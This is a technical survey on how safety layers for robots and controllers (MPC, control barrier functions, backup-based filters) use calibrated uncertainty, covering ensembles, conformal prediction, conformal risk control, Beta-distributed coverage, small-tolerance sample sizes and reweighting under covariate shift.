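# Calibrated uncertainty for safety layers: constraint tightening, risk-sensitive objectives and distributionally robust methods

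## Safety layers and the forms of uncertainty they can use

A safety layer checks, corrects or blocks the actions proposed by a controller or model, which is called the nominal policy. Engineers place a safety layer between a machine and its controller because the controllers that perform best, including trained neural networks, often have no safety guarantee. A layer that acts on each control command is also called a safety filter.

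The layer repeats one cycle, in a robot many times a second. The nominal policy proposes an action, and a model of the system predicts the states that would follow. On those predicted states the layer evaluates a safety margin h, a number that is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. If the margin holds, the action goes through unchanged. If it fails, the layer substitutes the nearest action that passes, or hands control to a backup manoeuvre prepared in advance. For a round robot near a round obstacle, *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) uses

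h(x) = ‖x − o‖² − (r₁ + r₂)²,

where x and o are the positions of robot and obstacle and r₁ and r₂ their radii. The margin reaches zero at the moment of contact.

A safety layer's check depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a robot that approaches an obstacle hidden from view. Its internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. A check on h would pass at every step because it would use the incorrect prediction. The safety layer therefore also needs an estimate of how wrong each prediction may be, in a form the check can use.

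### Three standard designs

Checking h only at the present moment is not enough, because a car at full speed one metre from a wall still has h > 0. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) says the fundamental problem of the field is that actions that violate nothing now can steer a system into states from which failure is unavoidable. The paper applies this idea to a hypothetical dialogue, where a filter would change an AI assistant's next utterance to specify a microwave-safe bowl. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedy that control engineers use, which is to find an invariant set, a set of states from which some permitted input always keeps the system inside the set. The standard designs differ mainly in how they represent that set.

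Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly optimises a short future plan and executes its first step. Safety enters as constraints on the plan,

h(xᵢ) ≥ 0 for i = 0, …, T − 1, and x_T in S,

where xᵢ is the state predicted i steps ahead, T is the length of the plan, and S is a small invariant set in which a simple local controller can hold the system for good. The MPC may itself be the task controller. To use it as a filter, the designer has it minimise the distance between its first input and the nominal one, so that the nominal command passes untouched whenever a safe continuation exists. The price is an optimisation over the whole horizon at every time step.

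A control barrier function (CBF) is a function of the state whose rate of decrease the filter limits, so that the system stays in its safe set. In discrete time the condition is

h(xₖ₊₁) − h(xₖ) ≥ −α(h(xₖ)),

with α an increasing function that satisfies α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. Take α(r) = 0.2r: the system may then use up at most a fifth of its remaining margin in any one step, and h can approach zero without crossing it. The filter picks the input closest to the nominal one that satisfies this single inequality, which is cheap. Finding a suitable h is the hard part. As *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) notes, h ≥ 0 alone does not ensure that any input within the machine's limits can satisfy the barrier condition. The distance formula above has exactly this weakness for a vehicle with weak brakes.

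The remaining design keeps a backup policy in reserve and checks that the system could still switch to it. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, write the check as a trajectory that follows the nominal policy for a time s and the backup policy for a further time b:

h(x(τ)) ≥ 0 for all τ in [0, s + b], and x(s + b) in S.

Model predictive shielding tests only the shortest s, one control interval, and switches to the backup when the test fails. Gatekeeper searches for the latest s that still passes, so it lets the nominal policy run in at least as many states. Such filters tend to be cautious because they judge safety on the backup trajectory, and may interrupt a nominal policy that would have stayed safe by itself. The backup also has to be chosen carefully. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists cases in which even an emergency stop is hazardous,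 such as when a robot is balancing or bearing a load.

### Noise in the world and ignorance of the model

Each of these inequalities contains a predicted state, and the prediction can be wrong for two reasons. The world may be noisy, as when wind gusts, wheels slip or sensors jitter, or the model may be wrong because its training data included too few relevant cases. Statisticians call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of outcomes exactly. More observations of the same kind reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, though measuring an additional feature may reduce the latter.

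Noise requires a permanent margin wide enough for the spread of outcomes. Ignorance requires more data and, until they arrive, keeping the system to states and commands that the existing data cover. A designer who confuses the two will either keep a margin that some test driving could have removed or go on collecting data that cannot help. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) combines both responses. Its method first rejects inputs that look unlike the training data, with a cap on the chance of rejecting a familiar trajectory by mistake, and then uses the predicted outcomes to choose among the remaining settings.

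Ignorance also depends on what the controller does. In the predictive controllers of *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (2026), the region of doubt around a prediction changes with the chosen input, although the size of the noise does not. An optimiser can therefore favour manoeuvres it can predict well. But this dependence makes planning reactions to future disturbances a non-convex problem, and the method uses only inputs fixed in advance.

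Noise remains even when the model is perfect. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, give the simplest case, a system whose next state is pure Gaussian noise. Such a system almost surely leaves any bounded safe region eventually. The paper therefore defines safety over a finite number of steps K, requiring the state to stay safe at every step up to K with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a chance constraint, and the tolerance δ is the violation probability that the designer accepts.

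A coin toss counts as noise, but somebody who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unambiguous only within a chosen model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and objects that researchers use the two terms for many separate concepts. It proposes instead separating uncertainty that new data would reduce from uncertainty that new data would not. This division is probably the useful one for a safety layer, since it corresponds directly to the choice between gathering data and keeping the margin.

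### What a predictor can report

A robot and a person are each modelled as a circle of radius 0.3 m, and a predictor places their centres 1.0 m apart at the next step. The safety margin is h = 1.0² − 0.6² = 0.64, and the robot may move because h ≥ 0. If the predictor also reports a confidence of 0.9, the inequality has no term for this confidence, and its effect depends on what it means. If it means that the person will be within 0.2 m of the predicted position nine times in ten, the smallest distance in that region is 0.8 m, and the robot may still move because the margin is 0.28. If it means within 0.5 m, the smallest distance is 0.5 m and the margin is −0.11, so the robot must stay where it is. If 0.9 is instead the probability that the detected object is a person, neither calculation applies.

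*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) calls for a robot to tie its uncertainty to a particular proposition or prediction and to the decision that depends on it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a single score can flag a software agent's output as risky but often does not show why it is risky or which recovery would help.

A bare score can still act as a gate, so that the system acts when the score is good and defers when it is bad. Gating only needs the score to rank cases correctly, whereas a constraint on h needs the size of the uncertainty. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, tested seven scores as gates on classifiers that recognise human activities. On one benchmark, acting only on the most confident tenth of predictions cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. The choice of score made almost no difference, but the threshold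 mattered a great deal. In a simple navigation simulation, the collision rate rose from 7.2% to 35.2% as looser thresholds let the robot act on its own more often. Collisions also rose substantially when the robot's fallback was to drive straight on instead of waiting safely. When the test data contained activities absent from training, the scores picked them out barely better than chance.

A single probability is more useful when it refers to a specific event, such as a 3% chance that this command leads to h < 0 within two seconds. The layer can compare that figure with δ. It can also weigh possible losses if the probability is calibrated, meaning that about 3% of the cases with this forecast do end in a violation. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) restates the result that, for a decision maker who maximises expected utility,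 acting as if a calibrated forecast were correct is better than any other rule that maps forecasts to actions. However, the probability doesn't show in which direction or how far to correct the command, so the layer must request a new probability for each alternative. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* also warns against multiplying the confidences of separate modules, because one mistaken object association can corrupt the task specification, the skill's input and the scene update together.

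A prediction set supplies the geometry. It is a region C that contains the true outcome with a stated probability, its coverage, and conformal prediction is a common way to build one from recorded errors. The layer computes the smallest h over the region and requires

min over y in C of h(y) ≥ 0,

as with the circle of 0.2 m above. Kiyani and colleagues prove that prediction sets are the right format for an agent who wants a guarantee of the kind "utility at least this high with probability 1 − δ". When only the coverage of the set is known, the best rule for that agent is to choose the action whose worst outcome inside the set is least bad. The set says nothing about which outcomes inside it are likely, and nothing about how bad things get outside. The second omission can dominate. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) studies expected loss under the worst distribution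 consistent with the coverage. With coverage of 95%, a loss of 1 inside the set and a possible loss of 100 outside, that worst expected loss is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, nearly all of it from outcomes the set excludes.

Samples are easier to obtain for complicated systems. The layer draws many possible futures, simulates each, and computes the fraction with h < 0. It can also average the loss over the worst fraction δ of the sampled futures, which estimates the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). Samples can represent curved, skewed or many-peaked distributions that no simple region fits, but they are weak on rare events. If 100 simulated futures contain no violation, the true violation probability can still be as high as 2.95% at 95% confidence, since 0.9705¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Showing that the probability is below one in a thousand at the same confidence would take roughly 3,000 runs without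 a violation for each candidate action. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical bound on the count of failures to decide how late a system may switch to its backup policy.

With a full probability distribution, the layer can compute the violation probability for any margin and compare it with any tolerance. Suppose the error in the predicted distance to the person is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Contact, at 0.6 m, is then two standard deviations from the prediction, so the collision probability is about 2.3%, which is within a tolerance of 5% but not 1%. This calculation is reliable only if the distribution has the right shape. Schoellig and colleagues give the example of a car on unknown terrain whose height follows a cosine, with no measurements along one stretch. A model built on matching periodic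 functions predicts well across the gap, but with the wrong functions or smoothness settings, the prediction is biased and the uncertainty band is too narrow. Predicting several steps ahead requires further approximations, because the model gives a distribution for only one step and the planner has to propagate it through nonlinear dynamics. A single distribution also describes noise without explicitly representing ignorance of the distribution itself, as *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) observes.

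Engineers usually try to detect what a model doesn't know by training an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same task from different random starting points. They take the spread of the models' predictions as a sign of doubt. The safety layer can use the spread to rank situations, penalise plans or refuse commands on which the models disagree. It cannot safely treat the spread as an error in metres, because models that converge to similar solutions agree closely even where their shared prediction is inaccurate. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) describes this limitation for networks that stand in for engineering simulations.

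In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested how well predictor disagreement matches actual error in the released model of a four-legged robot. The model is a set of five predictors, and their disagreement serves as a penalty when a policy trains inside it. Over 100 predicted steps, the spread ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it was much too small. An interval of one standard deviation contained the true value 4.6% of the time instead of the expected 68%. This is partly because the code feeds all five predictors their average prediction at each step, so their differences cannot build up as the error does. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own prediction, coverage rose to 33%. Rescaling the released spread on held-out episodes corrected the interval of one standard deviation but not that of two, and a small δ depends on the wider one. The measurements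 cover one robot, one gait and one dataset.

Even the ranking of errors by model disagreement can fail in unfamiliar conditions. For one family of learned simulators, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation between disagreement and error of 0.678 when actions came from the task policy and 0.027 when they were random. *Position* (2026) shows that, for classifiers, the standard information measure of disagreement cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of models, however unusual the input.

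A set of plausible models turns the spread into a definite claim. Curi and colleagues write it as

M = { f : |f − μ| ≤ βσ },

where μ is the predicted next state, σ the model's reported uncertainty at that state and input, and β a scaling factor. Their calibrated-model assumption is that, with probability at least 1 − δ′, the true dynamics lie within βσ of μ at all states and all inputs jointly. The word "jointly" carries the weight. An optimiser searches through many inputs and tends to settle where the model errs in its favour, so a bound that holds for each input separately would not protect it. From M the layer can compute a worst case: Curi and colleagues choose the input closest to the nominal one for which the expected safety cost stays below a limit under every model in the set. If that procedure violates safety with probability at most δ when the assumption holds, the total violation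 probability is at most δ + δ′.

The trouble is β. For Gaussian processes, a family of models that report μ and σ directly, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a valid choice:

β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ′)).

Here R bounds the noise, λ is the noise variance that the model assumes, and the matrix K records how similar the data points are to one another. These are all known or can be reasonably guessed. The remaining term, ‖f‖, measures how complex the unknown function is relative to the smoothness that the model assumes, so it depends on the function that nobody knows. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers cannot currently derive a bound on ‖f‖ from ordinary prior knowledge, and *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) describes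 the problem as largely unsolved. Fiedler and colleagues found that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt, a popular algorithm for tuning controllers without trying unsafe settings, had set β by rule of thumb and so lost its theoretical guarantee. Their alternative bases safety on a limit to how steeply the function can change, which an engineer may be able to estimate. This is still an assumption about the function, but according to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions on the unknown dynamics.

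The probabilities themselves may also be uncertain, in which case the natural way to report them is as a set of distributions. Statisticians call a closed, convex set of distributions a credal set, and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses such sets because a single distribution cannot represent uncertainty about its own probabilities. The layer computes a lower and an upper probability of violation. When the set is built from a few models, these are simply the lowest and highest probabilities that the models give. If three models give collision probabilities of 1%, 2% and 8%, their average of 3.7% is within a 5% tolerance, but the upper probability of 8% is not. Control engineers more often use an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance (the radius) of a reference distribution. With either kind of set, the layer does not weight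 the members by plausibility, so one implausible distribution can decide the outcome. The radius raises the same difficulty as β. Cherenson and colleagues assume that it is known, and suggest treating it as a tuning parameter when it is not.

Designers use these estimates in three main ways. Constraint tightening replaces a safety constraint with a stricter one whose extra margin absorbs the prediction error. Risk-sensitive objectives and constraints give extra weight to bad outcomes, so they favor a safer plan with a lower average over one with a good average and a dangerous tail. Distributionally robust methods require the plan to be safe under every distribution in an ambiguity set.

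### When deployment differs from the data

All of these forms derive their numbers from recorded data, and the numbers apply in deployment only to the extent that conditions there resemble those data. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution met in deployment and that of the calibration data, the held-out cases on which the designer measured the prediction errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classifies distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution of the predictor's input x and the outcome y changes.

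In a covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a vision model trained on daytime images runs at night. In a concept shift, the inputs look the same but lead to different outcomes. For example, if a car's sensors do not register ice, braking from the same speed with the same pedal force will take a longer distance on an icy road than the inputs suggest. In a label shift, the frequency of each outcome changes, but each outcome still produces the same kind of input. Covariate shift is easier to notice than concept shift, because the layer can compare new inputs with old ones before anything goes wrong, whereas concept shift can be detected only from outcomes, once the predictions begin to miss.

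The system's own actions can cause the change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital triage model that alters which patients arrive, while the relation between their symptoms and conditions stays the same. The mechanism is more direct for robots. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how small errors accumulate in policies trained to imitate an expert, carrying the robot into situations that the expert's data never contained, where it makes larger errors.

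Researchers do not all count this as shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes changes in the data that come only from updates to the policy's parameters, because the process that generates the data has stayed the same. That convention suits comparisons of learning algorithms. For a safety layer, it is safer to count these changes as shift, because a new policy visits states where nobody has measured the predictor's errors, even if the physics has not changed.

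## Calibrating an estimate on representative data

If deployment matches the calibration data, a designer needs only recorded cases with known outcomes to turn a bare score, an ensemble's spread or a predicted position into an estimate with a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only on average, and some of what it averages over matters a great deal for safety.

### Calibrated probabilities

To measure how closely forecast probabilities match observed frequencies, engineers sort n forecasts into bins of similar probability and compute the expected calibration error,

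ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |f_b − p_b|,

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, p_b is their average probability, and f_b is the fraction of them in which the event happened. If 100 commands had an average predicted collision probability of 5% and nine of them ended in a collision, the gap in that bin is four percentage points.

A model can separate dangerous commands from safe ones well and still be badly calibrated. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, trained a network to predict collisions in a simulator of manipulation tasks, with and without a training term that penalises miscalibration. The term barely changed the chance that a colliding case received a higher forecast than a harmless one (0.88 with it, 0.87 without), but it reduced the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.04. Temperature scaling takes less computation. It divides the network's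 raw outputs by a constant fitted on held-out data, which leaves their order unchanged. In one training run it reduced the calibration error from 0.072 to 0.052.

Even an error of 0.04 is large for a safety threshold, since it is four times a 1% tolerance. The measure also weights each bin by its number of forecasts, so a serious error confined to a few cases barely changes it. About 12% of the cases in this experiment were collisions, so a model that forecast 12% for every command would have an error near zero but would be useless for choosing between commands.

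With a prediction set, the designer instead chooses the coverage in advance, say 90%, and the method adjusts the size of the set to reach it.

### Split conformal prediction

The standard method for building such sets is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) set out in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The designer trains the predictor on one part of the data and keeps n other cases as the calibration set. A score s(x, y) measures how badly the prediction from input x missed the outcome y. For a robot near a pedestrian, it can be the distance between the predicted and actual positions. The designer computes the n scores, sorts them, and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where

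k = ⌈(1 − δ)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input x, the prediction set contains every outcome whose score would be at most q:

C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ q }.

In the pedestrian example, this is a disc of radius q around the predicted position. With 20 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, k is 19, so q is the second-largest of the 20 errors.

The n + 1 in the formula matters most when the dataset is small. With 20 recorded cases, a designer who left it out would take the 18th score, which covers 90% of those cases but only 18/21, or about 86%, of new ones. The 19th score covers 19/21, or about 90.5%, of new ones.

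These fractions follow from a ranking argument, which assumes that the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. Successive frames of one drive usually aren't exchangeable, because neighbouring frames have similar errors. A designer who counts 10,000 such frames as 10,000 cases therefore overstates the evidence.

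Now place the new case's score among the n calibration scores, and assume there are no ties. Since every order is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. If its rank is k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it. The k-th smallest calibration score, q, is then larger than the new score, and the set contains the true outcome. If its rank is higher than k, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so it exceeds q and the set misses. Therefore

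P(y in C(x)) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

Ties can only raise this probability. The argument does not depend on the predictor's quality or the shape of the error distribution. A poor predictor has the same coverage as a good one, but its prediction sets are larger.

The predictor must not have trained on the calibration cases, because a model usually fits its training data too closely and the scores would be too small. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe full conformal prediction, which needs no held-out data but retrains the model for every candidate outcome. That retraining would take too long for a layer that runs many times a second.

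Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the score the most important choice in practice. Using plain distance as the score gives the same radius everywhere, which may be too wide in an empty corridor and too narrow in a crowd. Dividing the distance by the model's uncertainty estimate σ(x) gives a radius of qσ(x), which is larger where the estimated uncertainty is higher. This suits an ensemble spread like the one Singh measured, which ranked errors well but was far too small. The designer calibrates q at the tolerance the layer will use instead of extrapolating from one standard deviation to two.

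The score can also change the shape of the set. If a pedestrian may turn left or right, the designer can use two predictors and score each outcome by its distance to the nearer prediction. The set then consists of two discs, and when q is small, the robot can use the space between them.

### Unlucky calibration sets and small tolerances

The coverage k/(n + 1) is an average over new cases and over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. But a manufacturer draws one set and may ship thousands of robots with the resulting threshold. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that coverage varies between calibration sets, following a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution when the cases are independent and the scores continuous. The guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution. With 100 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, about one set in 18 gives coverage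 below 85%. If the manufacturer draws such a set, every robot that uses its threshold has this lower coverage, even though other possible sets would raise the average.

No method can promise a coverage of 1 − δ for every calibration set without assumptions about the distribution, because a finite sample does not determine the tail. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, therefore study a guarantee that holds for all but a fraction β of calibration sets:

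P( coverage ≥ 1 − δ ) ≥ 1 − β,

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. To obtain it, the designer uses a higher-ranked score as the threshold. Let q* be the true threshold, below which exactly a fraction 1 − δ of all scores fall. The j-th smallest calibration score is too low only if at least j of the n calibration scores fall below q*. The number that do so has a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability 1 − δ. The exact rule takes the smallest j for which

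P( Binomial(n, 1 − δ) ≥ j ) ≤ β.

The Hoeffding rule replaces this calculation with a simple formula, raising the quantile level from 1 − δ to 1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)). The added term does not shrink with δ, so the rule becomes very wasteful at small tolerances. A Bernstein rule accounts for the variance of the count and is less wasteful there. These rules all correct the quantile's level, whereas the distributionally robust alternative in the same paper adds a fixed amount to the quantile's value.

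If even the largest calibration score is too low for a rule, the threshold becomes infinite and the prediction set contains every outcome. A safety layer could not then approve anything. The table gives the smallest calibration set that avoids this. The average-coverage column follows from the ranking argument, which needs n ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. The other columns give Long and colleagues' figures for β = 0.05.

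| Tolerance δ | Average coverage only | Exact rule | Bernstein rule | Hoeffding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 29 | 172 | 170 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 | 343 | 639 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 | 1,712 | 15,178 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2,995 | 17,119 | 1,499,866 |

The minimum number of calibration cases for the exact rule is the smallest n for which (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ β. The same formula gives the number of simulated futures needed when none of them contains a violation. With the minimum number of cases, the threshold equals the largest error in the calibration set, so a single sensor glitch can determine the safety margin of every robot. A stable margin requires several times as many cases.

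A tolerance of 0.001 may also be less strict than it sounds. A layer that makes ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour, so if each prediction set misses with probability 0.001, the expected number of misses is 36 an hour. Most misses do no harm, since the pedestrian has to leave the predicted region in a dangerous direction, but a guarantee for each prediction is still much weaker than the same guarantee for a whole journey.

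Long and colleagues tested the rules on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with an existing image classifier. The score was one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. In each of 1,000 trials they drew 1,000 images at random for calibration and measured coverage on the other 49,000, so the cases were exchangeable by construction. Both δ and β were 0.1.

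Split conformal prediction had an average coverage of 90.1%, as the theory predicts, but its coverage reached 90% in only 54.7% of trials. The exact rule reached 90% in 90.4% of trials, with an average coverage of 91.2%. At this sample size, the exact rule uses the 913th smallest score as its threshold, and split conformal prediction uses the 901st. The exact rule's sets contained 2.0 labels on average, compared with 1.8 for split conformal prediction and 2.7 for the Hoeffding rule, which reached 90% in every trial. Since the exact rule adds only about 0.2 labels per set here, there is little reason to omit it from a safety layer when the calibration cases are independent.

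### Rare situations

Coverage also averages over situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in 2% of a robot's encounters, and the prediction set misses every time. If it misses in 3% of the other encounters, the overall miss rate is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.9%. The sets therefore meet a 5% tolerance while failing in every encounter of the most dangerous kind. More calibration data with the same mix of encounters would not reveal the problem unless somebody examined the dangerous ones separately.

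Ideally, coverage would be at least 1 − δ for each input x, but Long and colleagues note that this is generally unattainable without assumptions about the distribution. When inputs vary continuously, the calibration set almost never contains the same input twice, and the errors at one input need not resemble those at its neighbours. Scores that adapt the size of the prediction set to the input often help in practice, but they still guarantee coverage only on average over inputs.

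A designer can define groups of situations in advance and compute a separate threshold for each, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. Coverage then holds within each group, but each group needs enough calibration cases. At δ = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the exact rule requires 299 encounters with pedestrians behind vans. If these make up 2% of all encounters, the designer has to record about 15,000 encounters to collect them, or stage them. The method also doesn't help with a hazard that nobody thought of, because the designer won't have defined a group for it.

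The commands the layer approves also form a group. If the set covers the true outcome with probability 1 − δ, the probability that the layer approves a command and a violation follows is at most δ. That probability is taken over all proposed commands, including those the layer rejects. If δ = 1% and the layer approves a fifth of proposals, up to 5% of the approved commands could end in a violation.

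### Bounding an expected loss

Coverage counts all misses equally, whether the pedestrian ends up a centimetre or a metre outside the disc. Conformal risk control instead limits the expected loss. *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Representations* (Yeh, 2026) describes this method using a setting λ, where a higher λ makes the system more aggressive. In a safety layer, λ could be the highest speed allowed near people, and the loss L could be how far the robot intrudes into a protected zone around a person.

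Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss in calibration case i at setting λ, B the largest possible loss, and ε the limit on the expected loss. The designer chooses the largest λ for which

(B + L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss in a new case is then at most ε. To see why, suppose the designer also knew the new case's loss, and let λ′ be the largest setting at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most ε. This setting does not depend on the order of the cases, and the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ′ equals their average, which is at most ε. The designer doesn't know the new loss and uses B in its place, so the chosen setting is never higher than λ′.

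The last step requires monotonicity, meaning that the loss in each case never falls as λ rises, so a setting below λ′ cannot have a larger loss than λ′. This condition can fail when a robot crosses a road, because a slower robot may stay longer in the path of a car, and a lower speed limit can then increase the loss. Non-monotone losses need other versions of the method. The limit on expected loss must also be achievable, so the expected loss at the most cautious setting has to be below ε.

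Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. For other losses too, the term B/(n + 1) takes up part of the limit ε. With B = 1 and ε = 0.01, it takes up the entire limit when n = 99 and about a tenth of it when n = 1,000. If the worst loss is 100 times larger, about 100 times as many cases are needed. The method also requires the loss of every recorded case at every candidate setting. These losses are easy to compute when λ is a threshold on a classifier's output, but a robot's logs contain only the speed at which it actually drove, so the losses at other speeds have to come from a simulator.

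Rare, severe losses can still occur when the expected loss is within the limit. Yeh extends the method to the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst outcomes, by applying the same procedure to a transformed loss that still increases with λ.

### Training the set for its decision

Designers usually apply these methods to a predictor that is already trained, and meeting the guarantee can then cause many errors of another kind. Yeh shows this with a network that marks tumours in colonoscopy images. The network marks a pixel as diseased when its predicted probability of disease exceeds λ, so raising λ makes it miss more diseased pixels and flag fewer healthy ones. When conformal risk control limited the expected share of missed tumour pixels to 1%, the network flagged 84.1% of healthy pixels as diseased. Further training with the usual loss reduced this only to 81.1%.

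Yeh's alternative, conformal risk training, includes the calibration step in training. One half of each batch of training images determines λ. The other half is used to measure false alarms at that λ. Training then adjusts the network to reduce them, accounting for how each change to the network also changes λ. False alarms fell to 46.5% of healthy pixels, while the share of missed tumour pixels stayed just under 1%. The cross-entropy loss, the usual training measure, was worse, at 11.9 instead of 2.8, so it was a poor guide to the network's value for this decision. After training, the designer calibrates again on fresh data, and the guarantee depends only on that step.

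Hu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Robustness Control*, question whether the prediction set needs its nominal coverage. In their setting, a decision maker picks the action whose worst loss over the set is smallest and reports that loss as a certificate. The actual loss must stay within the certificate with probability at least 1 − δ. Coverage of 1 − δ is sufficient for this but not necessary. For example, a pedestrian who walks away from the robot faster than predicted leaves the prediction set without making the robot's action any less safe.

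Hu and colleagues therefore train the set to make the certificate as small as possible while ensuring that the actual loss stays within it often enough. They tested this on portfolios of 15 US stocks with δ = 0.1, defining loss as the negative of the day's percentage return. With ordinary conformal sets, the certificate averaged 6.345 and held in 99.9% of test cases, far more often than required. Training the sets reduced the average to 1.028, and the certificate held in 90.8% of cases. Training alone meets the target only approximately. Another version also adjusts the set's size on held-out data, which guarantees the target for any number of calibration cases, provided the data are exchangeable.

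Sets trained in this way are valid only for the decision they were trained on. In a two-asset example from the same paper, the certificate held 90% of the time, although the set contained the true outcome only 56% of the time. If another part of the system relied on that set to contain the outcome, it would be wrong 44% of the time.

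## Keeping the estimate calibrated when conditions change

Prediction sets lose coverage when conditions change after calibration, and the loss can't be seen from the sets alone. Long and colleagues measured it on ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet photographs with artificial noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. In each of 200 trials, they calibrated an image classifier on 1,000 clean photographs, with a target coverage of 90%, and tested it on corrupted versions of the other 49,000. With Gaussian noise, the average coverage of split conformal prediction was 87% at the lowest severity and 50% at the highest. Predicted probabilities also become less reliable. In an early benchmark, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues found that the quality of classifiers' uncertainty estimates fell as the shift grew, whichever method produced them.

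A visible change in conditions does not always matter. Long and colleagues also predicted the positions of vehicles six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and heading. The errors hardly changed between calibration in Boston and testing in Singapore, because they depend on how vehicles move and not on the city. But when the calibration set contained only vehicles driving straight and the test set only turning ones, coverage fell to 66.9%.

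No method can restore coverage from the calibration data alone. A robot's cameras might record identical scenes in two towns, even though pedestrians wait at the kerb in one and step into the road in the other. A robot calibrated elsewhere has no data to distinguish the towns until somebody crosses, so a threshold small enough to be useful where pedestrians wait may fail where they step out. Every method therefore needs either outcomes recorded during deployment or an assumption about how deployment differs from calibration.

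### Reweighting the calibration data

Under covariate shift, where only the inputs change, the calibration set contains the right kinds of cases in the wrong proportions, and the designer can correct the proportions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case the weight

w(x) = (probability density of x in deployment) / (probability density of x in calibration).

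The threshold q for a new input x is the smallest value for which

Σ w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the sum in the numerator runs over the calibration cases with scores of at most q. If all weights are equal, this is the split conformal threshold.

The proof adapts the ranking argument. Suppose we know all n + 1 cases but not which one is new. Without a shift, each is equally likely to be the new one. With a covariate shift, case i is the new one with probability proportional to w(xᵢ), so the weighted quantile has the same coverage as the ordinary quantile has under exchangeability. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the designer can leave out any constant factor.

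For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration encounters with pedestrians took place at night, but half of all encounters in deployment do. Each night encounter has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each daytime encounter a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A few heavy cases now largely determine the threshold, so it varies more between calibration sets. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

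(Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)²,

which gives 360 here instead of 1,000. The new input's own weight also counts towards the total, and no calibration score can make up for it. At night its share is 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the threshold at night is therefore infinite, although 1,000 cases would be just enough without the shift.

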